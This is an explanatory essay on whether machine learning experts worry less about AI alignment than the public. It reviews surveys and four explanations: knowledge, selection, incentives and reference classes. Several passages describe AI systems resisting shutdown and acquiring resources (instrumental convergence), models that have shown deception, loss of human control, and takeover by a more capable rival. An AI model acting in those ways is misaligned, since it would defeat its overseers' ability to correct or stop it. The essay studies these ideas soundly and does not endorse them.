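# Machine learning expertise and concern about AI alignment: what the evidence shows and what might explain it

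## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be once systems are at least as capable as people, and about how much damage a failure could do. A recurring claim in that dispute is that the people who worry least about alignment are those who best understand machine learning, the techniques for learning from data that lie behind nearly all modern AI. Some find this reassuring because the experts understand the technology and most other people don't. Others accept the pattern but attribute it to who enters and stays in the field, what researchers stand to gain, or the past technologies they compare AI with.

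Whether there is a pattern to explain at all depends on which people one compares, and on what one counts as worry.

### Getting what you ask for

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarized the problem in 2014 when he wrote that with a highly advanced system, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He was commenting on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of machines taking over is a kind of religious mythology that distracts engineers from real problems.

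The gap between what people ask for and what they want is familiar from everyday requests. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, use the example of asking a friend to get you coffee. The friend pours a cup from the pot or buys one, and you don't have to tell them not to bring a bag of raw beans or grab a stranger's cup.

Russell's reason for expecting trouble with machines is partly mathematical. Designers give a system an objective, which is a score to maximize. Suppose the system can affect n features of the world and the objective depends on only k of them. The system will sacrifice any of the other features for a slightly higher score, often pushing them to extreme values. For example, a program that plans delivery routes to save time and fuel, with no measure of noise in its score, will send trucks down residential streets at 3 a.m. if that saves a litre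 of diesel. A strong planner will find this route even though a weak one might miss it. Russell added that a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and that most tasks go better with more resources, so a capable system has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its task is. Safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

A really capable system would probably understand what people meant, as the friend with the coffee does, but it might not act on that understanding. Disagreements about alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to achieve alignment in systems at or above human ability, are partly about how reliably training can make a system act on the intentions it understands. People also define alignment differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as ensuring that AI systems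 reliably pursue human values and interests. That is more demanding than doing what the user intends, since some users intend harm, so two people who give different answers about difficulty may have different tasks in mind.

### Appeals to the experts

The argument over what experts think began before most of the data was collected. After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced alarm, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher and turned to people who were, starting with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of prestigious researchers who were worried.

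In March 2016 the main American association for AI research asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when we will achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years and 25 percent never. Etzioni's article had a subtitle to the effect that, among the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

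Etzioni had asked researchers about dates, and Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked them about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", though he thought the danger was serious. They preferred an earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or worse for humanity. That question is better for measuring concern, although "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe. In a published response, Etzioni defended his data as unique and said that time would tell.

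Appeals to expert worry became more prominent in May 2023, when, as Field recounts, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, have both warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks the chance of that is effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses at the probability of catastrophe, including 0 percent from LeCun, about 50 percent from Hinton, and almost 100 percent from the long-time safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A poor understanding of neural networks can hardly explain the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. Lists of famous names therefore won't settle much, and the useful evidence has to come from larger groups.

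### Three measures of concern

Etzioni mistook an answer about timing for an answer about danger. This mistake is easy to repeat because researchers have measured concern in at least three ways.

The loosest measure is general feeling about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. A person can be more concerned than excited because of job losses, fake videos or loneliness, without having thought about alignment.

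Another measure, known in the field as p(doom), is the probability a person gives to an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked machine learning researchers several versions of this question in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one, they told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The version about control comes closest to alignment, since the more general wordings also cover other causes, such as a war fought with AI weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), and that each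 person's estimate combines guesses about alignment difficulty with guesses about timing, governance and ways of failing.

The measure closest to the claim is how difficult people judge alignment to be. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument and asked whether it described an important problem, how valuable it was to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem was compared with others in AI. Most called it important and harder than the others.

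The same person can show high concern on one of these measures and low concern on the others. Imagine a researcher who considers alignment one of the hardest problems in computing and sees a 50 percent chance that it will still be unsolved when it matters. She trusts governments to keep unaligned systems locked away, so she sees only a 10 percent chance that someone would release one anyway, and a 20 percent chance that the harm would then be permanent. Multiplied together, these give a 1 percent chance of permanent harm. She also loves what AI has done for medical imaging and tells pollsters that she is more excited than concerned. She is among the most worried people in her field about alignment difficulty, but she shows little concern on the other two measures. Her neighbour, an illustrator who has lost half his commissions to image generators, would show the opposite pattern.

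### Who counts as an expert, and compared with whom

"Those who know most worry least" can also refer to three different comparisons. One compares experts with the general public, as Pew did. Another compares machine learning researchers with safety specialists, whose main work is reducing risks from AI. The third compares experienced machine learning researchers with newer ones. These comparisons can give different results. For example, machine learning researchers overall could be less worried than the public, while safety specialists, many of whom also know machine learning well, are more worried than either group.

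Studies usually identify experts by whether they have published. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. By this test, a student who co-wrote one paper counts the same as the head of a laboratory, and an engineer who builds large systems without publishing doesn't count. The choice of venues also affects who is included. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six left out the top conferences on AI and ethics. Pew Research Center surveyed people who had written for or presented at 21 conferences, whose subjects included business, policy and social science, so some of its "AI experts" may never have trained a model.

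Citations, the number of times other papers refer to a person's work, are a measure of influence. They accumulate with age and run higher in crowded subfields, whatever the person knows about alignment. Years in the field measure exposure, but not what the person was exposed to. Someone with twenty years' experience in 2023 had spent most of them before large language models existed. The choice between these measures can change whether expertise appears to go with more concern or less. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of all respondents gave at least a 5 percent probability to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The figure was 62 percent among those with 100 or more citations and 48 percent among those with 20 or more years in their field. A writer could pick whichever measure supported their case, though Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority made little difference.

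Measuring knowledge directly seems better, but it is difficult. Field asked 111 people with machine learning training or experience to rate their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Self-ratings are quick to collect, but confident people can overrate themselves. A test with right and wrong answers would fix that, but choosing what to test is a harder problem. One of Field's advanced machine learning terms was "Markov random fields", a statistical tool that someone could train language models for years without needing, and 41 percent of his respondents had at most heard of it. For instrumental convergence, a safety term, the figure was 63 percent. So a person can be an expert in machine learning and still know little about the arguments for how it might go wrong. Field borrows computer scientist Roman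 Yampolskiy's comparison that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Forecasting is a separate skill that neither kind of knowledge provides.

### Correlation, confounding and nonresponse

Nearly all the evidence on expertise and concern consists of correlations. A correlation is a tendency of two things to go together, measured from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 5 percent, so the link is weak. It is also unclear which one leads to the other. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but people who already worry could just as well be the ones who go and read it. Grace and colleagues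 raise the same doubt about their own finding that researchers who had thought more about the topic gave higher probabilities of disaster.

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both of two things that appear to be related. Gender is an example in the Pew data. Among experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public, a gap of 39 points. But men were more hopeful than women among both experts (63 percent against 36) and the public (22 percent against 12). These figures imply that roughly three in four of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would fall to about 50 percent and the gap to about 33 points, so gender accounts for perhaps only six of the 39 points. Analysts can make the same correction for age or education if they have the data.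 It is much harder to correct for the enthusiasm that may have drawn people into AI.

Nonresponse bias occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't, and it can be large. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and a quarter of them reply, but only about one in nine of the others do. The survey then has about 75 people from each group, so half the sample is worried when the true share is 30 percent. The response rate in this invented example is 15 percent, the same as in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. Field's had about 10 percent. Public polls have the same problem. Pew Research Center got responses from 91 percent of the panel members it approached, but the rate was 3 percent after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pew can weight its public sample to match the population on characteristics like education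 and party. There is no census of AI experts to match, so their answers are unweighted.

Whether refusals bias a survey depends on why people decline. Mitchell ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who e-mail her asking for more work. Refusals for that reason bias the results only if busy people hold different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his bias the results towards worry.

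Grace and colleagues tried to limit this. They offered $50, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and compared random samples of people who had and had not responded. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as invitees in general. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers did not dominate the sample. But these checks relied on public facts about people, not on the opinions of those who did not respond. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering any questions, and nobody knows how many of them left for Dietterich's reason.

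## Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose machine learning researchers in a survey rate the risk of an extinction-level outcome lower than the public does. The difference could come from what the researchers know, who went into the field, what they stand to gain, or what they compare AI with, and the survey alone isn't enough to determine which.

The four explanations are knowledge, selection, incentives and reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different testable predictions.

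| Explanation | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Concern falls steadily as expertise rises. Teaching people machine learning lowers it. Experts and others differ most on technical questions. | Beginners and veterans worry equally. A course changes nobody's mind. The gap is just as wide on political questions. |
| Selection | Future researchers worry less than their classmates before their first course. Worried people leave the field or move into safety work. | Entrants are as worried as their classmates, and the same people become calmer over time. |
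| Incentives | Concern differs by employer. Views shift when people change jobs. | Similar people give similar answers whoever pays them, and keep their views when they move. |
| Reference classes | People who agree on the facts still disagree about the risk, even after seeing the same new evidence. | People who see the same evidence come to agree. |

### Knowledge of the technology

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a blunt version of the knowledge explanation in an interview, *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). Like Marginal Revolution two years earlier, he pointed out that the famous people raising the alarm "don't work in AI themselves". He said that people who work in the field know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product.

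The idea is that building systems teaches people how narrow an impressive skill can be. Someone who watches a program translate a novel might assume that it could also edit one, because a human translator probably could. An engineer who has spent six months getting the program to handle footnotes would not assume this. If fears about AI start from assumptions like these, they should shrink as people learn more. But Brooks was talking about what AI could do in 2017, and his argument gets weaker as AI becomes able to do more. It also doesn't address how a system would behave if it became as capable as people fear.

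Yann LeCun's version deals with safety directly. Fortune (2023) reported that at a press event in Paris in June 2023, he accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people but called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He thought people were anxious because they couldn't imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe, and he compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In an interview for Time's *Yann LeCun*, he said that it takes little skill to think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise".

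This explains quite well why people without training are easily frightened, but it explains less well why experts should feel calm. In 1930 the best engineers couldn't have explained how to make a turbojet safe either, since nobody had built one. Any confidence they had would have come from having seen engineers make other dangerous machines safe. LeCun's confidence likewise rests partly on his choice of aviation as the comparison. As Time's editors noted, aviation became as safe as it is now through trial and error, which works only if enough people survive the errors.

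If knowledge reduces concern, people who know more should worry less. A professor should worry less than a doctoral student, who should worry less than someone who has taken one course. If concern drops between the public and first-year students but not over the next twenty years of learning, knowledge is probably not the main cause. The gap between researchers and the public should also depend on the question, because a researcher's training helps her judge whether a system could hide its aims from its testers much more than it helps her judge whether China and the United States would sign a treaty. If researchers are 20 points less worried than the public on both questions, they may just be more optimistic people.

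The best test would be for a university to offer a free machine learning course, admit half of the applicants by lottery, and ask all of them about AI a year later. The lottery would make the two halves roughly alike at the start, so a large difference in concern at the end would almost certainly come from the course.

### When worry comes first

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the safety literature, which is the knowledge explanation in reverse. Among his respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

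As with instrumental convergence, though, the doubts may have come before the reading. This would be reverse causation, in which the apparent effect is actually the cause.

Reverse causation can produce large differences in concern between readers and non-readers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI alignment. Half of those 20 read up on AI safety, and so do a tenth of the other 80. Of the 18 readers, 10 are worried (56 percent), compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12 percent). Someone who surveyed them at this point might conclude that the reading had been very persuasive.

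Something like this probably happened in Field's sample, since most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship. People who apply for such a fellowship are presumably worried already, and they learn the vocabulary once they are there. A person can also read because she is worried and then become more worried by reading. To separate the two effects, researchers have to record people's views before they start reading, or randomly assign what they read.

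Reverse causation could also hide a calming effect of technical knowledge. If some teenagers study machine learning because AI frightens them and they want to make it safe, many experts may be worried even if every course they took calmed them a little.

### Who enters and who stays

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 300 are worried about AI. Few of the worried students want to spend their careers building it, so only 4 percent go into machine learning, compared with 10 percent of the other 700. That makes 12 worried entrants and 70 unworried ones. Career choice alone lowers the worried share from 30 percent of the students to 15 percent of the entrants (12 of 82), without anyone having learned anything.

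Then 6 of the 12 move into safety work. If a survey counts them as safety specialists instead of machine learning researchers, 6 of the remaining 76 researchers are worried, or 8 percent. The 6 who moved still know as much machine learning as before, and including them would bring the figure back to 15 percent. The definition of an expert can therefore nearly halve the level of concern in a survey's results.

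Gradual departures can even look like the effect of knowledge. Suppose that 10 percent of the worried researchers leave each year, and 2 percent of the others. After ten years, about 4 worried and 57 unworried people remain from the original 82, so the worried share has fallen from 15 percent to 7. A survey of people at different career stages would find that concern falls steadily with experience, just as the knowledge explanation predicts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following the same people over time. If knowledge reduces concern, individuals will change their answers, whereas under selection the people who stay will keep giving the same answers and the average will fall because worried people leave at a higher rate.

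Selection can also raise concern. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that believing AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers. Someone with that belief can reasonably see a serious chance that the change will be for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, because people who expect disaster may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

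This would reverse the result for the 1,000 students. If 12 percent of the worried students and 5 percent of the others had gone into machine learning, 36 of the 71 entrants would be worried, or 51 percent. So researchers need to know which students are more eager to join, not just that selection happens, and they need to ask them before their first course.

### Jobs, pay and reputation

A person whose income, status or research budget depends on AI has reasons to play down its dangers. She may keep her worries to herself, or she may come to believe what suits her. An anonymous survey can reveal worries she hides, but it can't correct for wishful thinking.

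Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 fits the idea that some researchers keep quiet. According to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he left to share his thoughts on AI more freely. His job had apparently limited what he said, but he must have had at least some of his worries before he left.

LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the threat in Paris but has since left. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and a professor at New York University. In May 2026 he still thought that fears of extinction were wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). If his job at Meta had produced his opinion, one might have expected it to change somewhat after he left. But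 he now chairs an AI company, so his interests may not have changed much. He has also defended this position in public for years, which would make it embarrassing to give up.

Axios also mentions chief executives who warn of existential risk. If money simply made people calm, they should be the least likely to do so. Their warnings may serve their interests by advertising how powerful their companies' products are, but if calm and alarm both count as signs of self-interest, no observation could count against the explanation. Its advocates need to say in advance which companies' staff will worry less. They also need to apply it to safety specialists, whose jobs depend on there being a danger.

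Job changes are useful evidence only if they come before the change in opinion. A researcher who grows worried and then resigns has changed employers because of her views. A better study would follow people who moved for unrelated reasons, such as a laboratory closing or a partner finding work abroad.

Even a clear financial interest doesn't show that money explains a whole camp's views. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recall that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience many of them mainly thought the government was overstepping its authority.

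### Electricity or a new species

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail that AI belongs in a reference class with earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because developers must turn new methods into products, people must start using those products, and organizations must change around them. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

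The slow pace matters for alignment because it gives people time to catch failures. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let such a system make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

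Their concern is low because they think AI can be controlled from outside the model, with measures such as monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They do not think alignment itself is easy. They call attempts to make models refuse misuse "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix this, since a model asked for a persuasive e-mail can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

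The opposing comparison is between AI and a new species that is more capable than humans. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived in their part of the world, and this didn't require humans to hate them. A capable rival with its own aims might look for ways around its off switch, which an electric motor doesn't do, so a good safety record with motors is weak evidence about rivals. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right, since a new species can also take over an island gradually.

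Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to quantify several such comparisons. When a more capable species arose, the share of other species that died out ranged from 0 to 67 percent, depending on which cases he counted, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent. For threatening inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity so far, he used a standard statistical rule to estimate the chance that another one would. After n inventions without an extinction, the rule gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 6 percent for seven inventions and 0.6 percent for 81. These figures are close to the two ends of his range, which had a weighted average of 3.9 percent.

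So comparing AI with earlier technology is not automatically reassuring. Humanity has made too few threatening inventions for a clean record to prove much, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Even which of the two comparisons gives the higher figure depends on the averaging method. With a geometric mean, which gives more weight to small values, the figure is 0.5 percent for species and 2.8 percent for inventions. Across all his comparisons, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

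Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction by AI has no reference class, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. They still draw qualitative lessons from past technologies, including electricity. But a government that treats AI like electricity is acting as though the risk were small, even if nobody has estimated its probability.

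### Same facts, different estimates

People who disagree about which comparison fits AI can reach very different risk estimates even when they agree on everything else. Suppose that Ana and Ben, both machine learning researchers, agree that the risk of disaster is 0.1 percent if AI resembles ordinary technology and 20 percent if it resembles a more capable rival agent. Ana puts 95 percent weight on ordinary technology and 5 percent on the rival, so her overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1 percent. Ben splits his weight evenly and gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 20, or about 10 percent. They may have read the same papers and trained the same models. Nearly all of the risk in both estimates comes from the rival, so they would gain little by arguing over whether the risk from ordinary technology is 0.1 percent or 0.2 percent.

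New evidence can widen the gap between their estimates, even if both respond to it correctly. Suppose they learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AI resembles a rival than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, Ana's odds on the rival double from 5:95 to 10:95, and her estimate of the risk rises to 2 percent. Ben's odds go from even to 2:1, and his estimate rises to 13 percent, so they are now further apart in percentage points. If they kept receiving evidence of this kind and agreed on what it meant, their disagreement would fade, and after ten such findings both estimates would be close to 20 percent.

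They might not agree on what it meant. Leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. Someone who fears a rival agent sees this as an early form of a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals. Ana and Ben could study the same deceptive model and each become more confident in their own view.

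Narayanan and Kapoor expect the two camps' differences to persist despite further research. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. The reference class explanation predicts this lasting disagreement, but stubbornness would also produce it. A better test would ask people what they think AI most resembles, then check whether their answers predict their risk estimates better than their training or employer does. Field found that his respondents' beliefs clustered around AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, which is at least consistent with the reference class explanation.

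The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a related division in 2022, and Field draws on it. People who take what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and consider thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems. Both groups can conclude that systems with the wrong objectives are a problem. The first might point to a social media feed that promotes whatever keeps people scrolling, and the second might describe an AI that turns the world into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible.

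Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and came to think that most machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach, though he also thinks its followers underrate data. One of his reasons, given in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, is that increases in scale have often changed what AI systems are like, as well as how well they perform. One of his examples is machine learning itself, which people had discussed since the 1950s but which became the dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. If he is right, researchers can know present systems extremely well and still be surprised by later ones. The engineers Brooks had in mind know how hard it is to make a robot work, but this should reassure them about much more capable machines only if they have good reason to expect those machines to resemble the ones they have built.

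## Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions

Testing whether experts worry less than the public requires asking both groups the same questions. Pew Research Center (2025) did this in the second half of 2024 with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

Pew listed 8,377 speakers and authors from conferences that ranged from technical venues such as NeurIPS to the AI in Finance Summit New York. About 12 percent of them completed the survey. Another 6,850 never logged on, but only 41 refused or gave up partway. So very few can have quit because they disliked the questions, as Thomas Dietterich did with Grace and colleagues' survey. The invitation may still have attracted enthusiasts. After a poor response to the first e-mails, Pew rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and offered a $25 gift card.

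### Where experts worry as much as everyone else

The two groups' answers differed widely on some questions and were nearly identical on others. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the answer shown. The 20-year forecasts come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*. The specific worries come from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), where "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

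| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |
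| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| AI will harm elections | 61 | 50 |
| AI will harm the news people get | 56 | 51 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56 | about 60 |

Experts' answers about elections and inaccurate information show more worry than the public's, but in the first row experts are more than three times as hopeful. A journalist who reported only some of the answers could therefore truthfully describe experts as either more worried or more hopeful than the public.

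The experts were not more optimistic than the public about everything, so a cheerful disposition alone does not explain their answers. The knowledge explanation fits some of the pattern. It predicts small gaps on political questions, and the gaps on elections and regulation are small. But the widest gap in the table, 50 points, is about how people do their jobs, which is mostly a question of economics.

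The experts' own prospects may explain more of this gap than their understanding of the technology. Among experts, 76 percent thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. A cashier who fears for her job hasn't necessarily misunderstood machine learning, since 73 percent of the experts also expected there to be fewer cashiers.

Pew's experts had a higher opinion of AI's abilities than the public did, which doesn't fit very well with Rodney Brooks's explanation that people in the field were calm because they know how hard it is to make anything work. For example, 51 percent of the experts thought AI would drive better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19 percent of the public. This may be why 62 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. The experts were more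 doubtful that AI would learn to think independently. About 48 percent called this unlikely within 20 years, while 40 percent of the public expected it.

The question about major harm comes closest to catastrophic risk. Experts were 15 percentage points less likely than the public to expect such harm and 28 points more likely to call it unlikely (46 percent against 18). Nearly half of the public chose neither answer. So the difference is due more to experts calling major harm unlikely than to the public expecting it.

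Even this item doesn't measure how difficult alignment is. Major harm could come from terrorists whose AI does exactly what they tell it to. And a researcher who thinks alignment is nearly impossible, but expects dangerous systems to be 30 years away, should answer that major harm within 20 years is unlikely. Pew's question about inaccurate information has a similar problem. It covers both small alignment failures, such as a chatbot inventing a court case when a lawyer wants a real one, and intended uses, such as a chatbot writing fake news for a propagandist.

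### Gender and employers

Pew's breakdowns allow a rough test of whether the gap comes from who the experts are or who pays them.

Gender explains little of the difference between experts and the public, although male and female experts differ a lot in their views. As calculated earlier, gender accounts for about six points of the 39-point gap over AI's effect on the country. Giving male and female experts equal weight raises the share of experts who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life from 15 to about 18 percent, far below the public's 51 percent. Female experts were also more likely than men in the general public to be hopeful about AI's effect on the country (36 percent versus 22 percent).

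Where experts work explains even less of the gap between them and the public. Among experts at private companies, 63 percent expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 55 percent at colleges and universities. If company pay were the main reason for experts' optimism, university experts' answers should be much closer to the public's, but they were still 38 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect. This doesn't fully rule out incentives, because professors also get grants, students and status from AI.

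Where experts worked made a much bigger difference when the question was about companies. Pew Research Center found that 39 percent of company experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of university experts and 59 percent of the public.

The incentive explanation predicts this result, but so do others. People who trust AI companies are presumably more willing to work for them, and employees may have seen their colleagues being careful in ways that outsiders don't know about. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so the company experts weren't just more trusting in general.

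### Whether people will lose control of AI

A German comparison bears more directly on alignment because it includes statements about AI escaping human control. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health", and each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of −20 means that people leaned towards "will not happen" and shouldn't be read as a probability.

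| In ten years | Experts' likelihood score | Public's likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| AI acts according to moral concepts | +11 | −32 |
| AI is always subordinate to us in working life | −15 | −5 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 |

Experts were calmer than the public about a loss of control because they thought it much less likely, not because they disliked the idea less. They rated its overall value at −51, compared with −46 among the public. Experts were more worried than the public about criminals and favouritism, which they rated as both more likely and more risky.

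This supports the claim that experts worry less about control, but it doesn't measure alignment difficulty. An expert could expect people to keep control over the next ten years because they think AI won't be powerful enough to take it. The experts in this survey did doubt that AI would be more intelligent than humans by then, with an average of −6 compared with the public's +18. They also leaned against the view that AI would always be subordinate at work, which is hard to reconcile with great confidence that it will obey.

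The sample was small and recruited informally. Brauner and colleagues started with their own academic networks and authors' public e-mail addresses, and they encouraged people to forward the invitation. Of the 119 people in the final sample, 62 described their knowledge as basic or well-informed rather than expert. Each person saw only 15 statements, so each statement got about 25 expert ratings on average. Given how widely the answers varied, that implies a margin of error of roughly 26 points for the experts' score on any one statement. The gaps on losing control (42 points) and on destroying humanity (56 points) are probably too big to be due to chance, but the 11-point gap on subordination could easily be.

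Averaged over all the statements, experts gave a risk score of 19 and the public 35, but the experts' lower scores partly repeat what the likelihood scores already show. Experts gave AI that destroys humanity a risk score of 31, and AI that "knows everything about me" a score of 74. They can hardly have thought that losing their privacy would be worse than everyone dying, so they must have been taking into account how likely each event was.

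Brauner and colleagues also tested how much people's views of risk affected their overall opinion of AI. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks among experts, and about twice as much among the public. Experts may discount risks they recognize, but this is unclear because risk had about the same influence in both groups when Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements instead of the people who rated them.

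### Likelihood and severity

An older American survey avoids the confusion about what "risk" means by asking about likelihood and severity separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 machine learning authors and 396 registered voters about 18 dangers from advanced AI, ranging from weaker privacy and biased hiring to human extinction. For each danger, people used one slider to rate its likelihood in the next decade or two, from 0 to 100 percent, and another to rate its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic."

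Voters rated the dangers as both more likely and more severe than experts did, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated that the difference was about twice as large for severity as for likelihood. Voters also gave higher likelihoods than experts for the existential dangers, which included extinction, the collapse of civilization and a dystopia run by AI. But both groups rated these dangers as less likely and more severe than economic or ethical ones.

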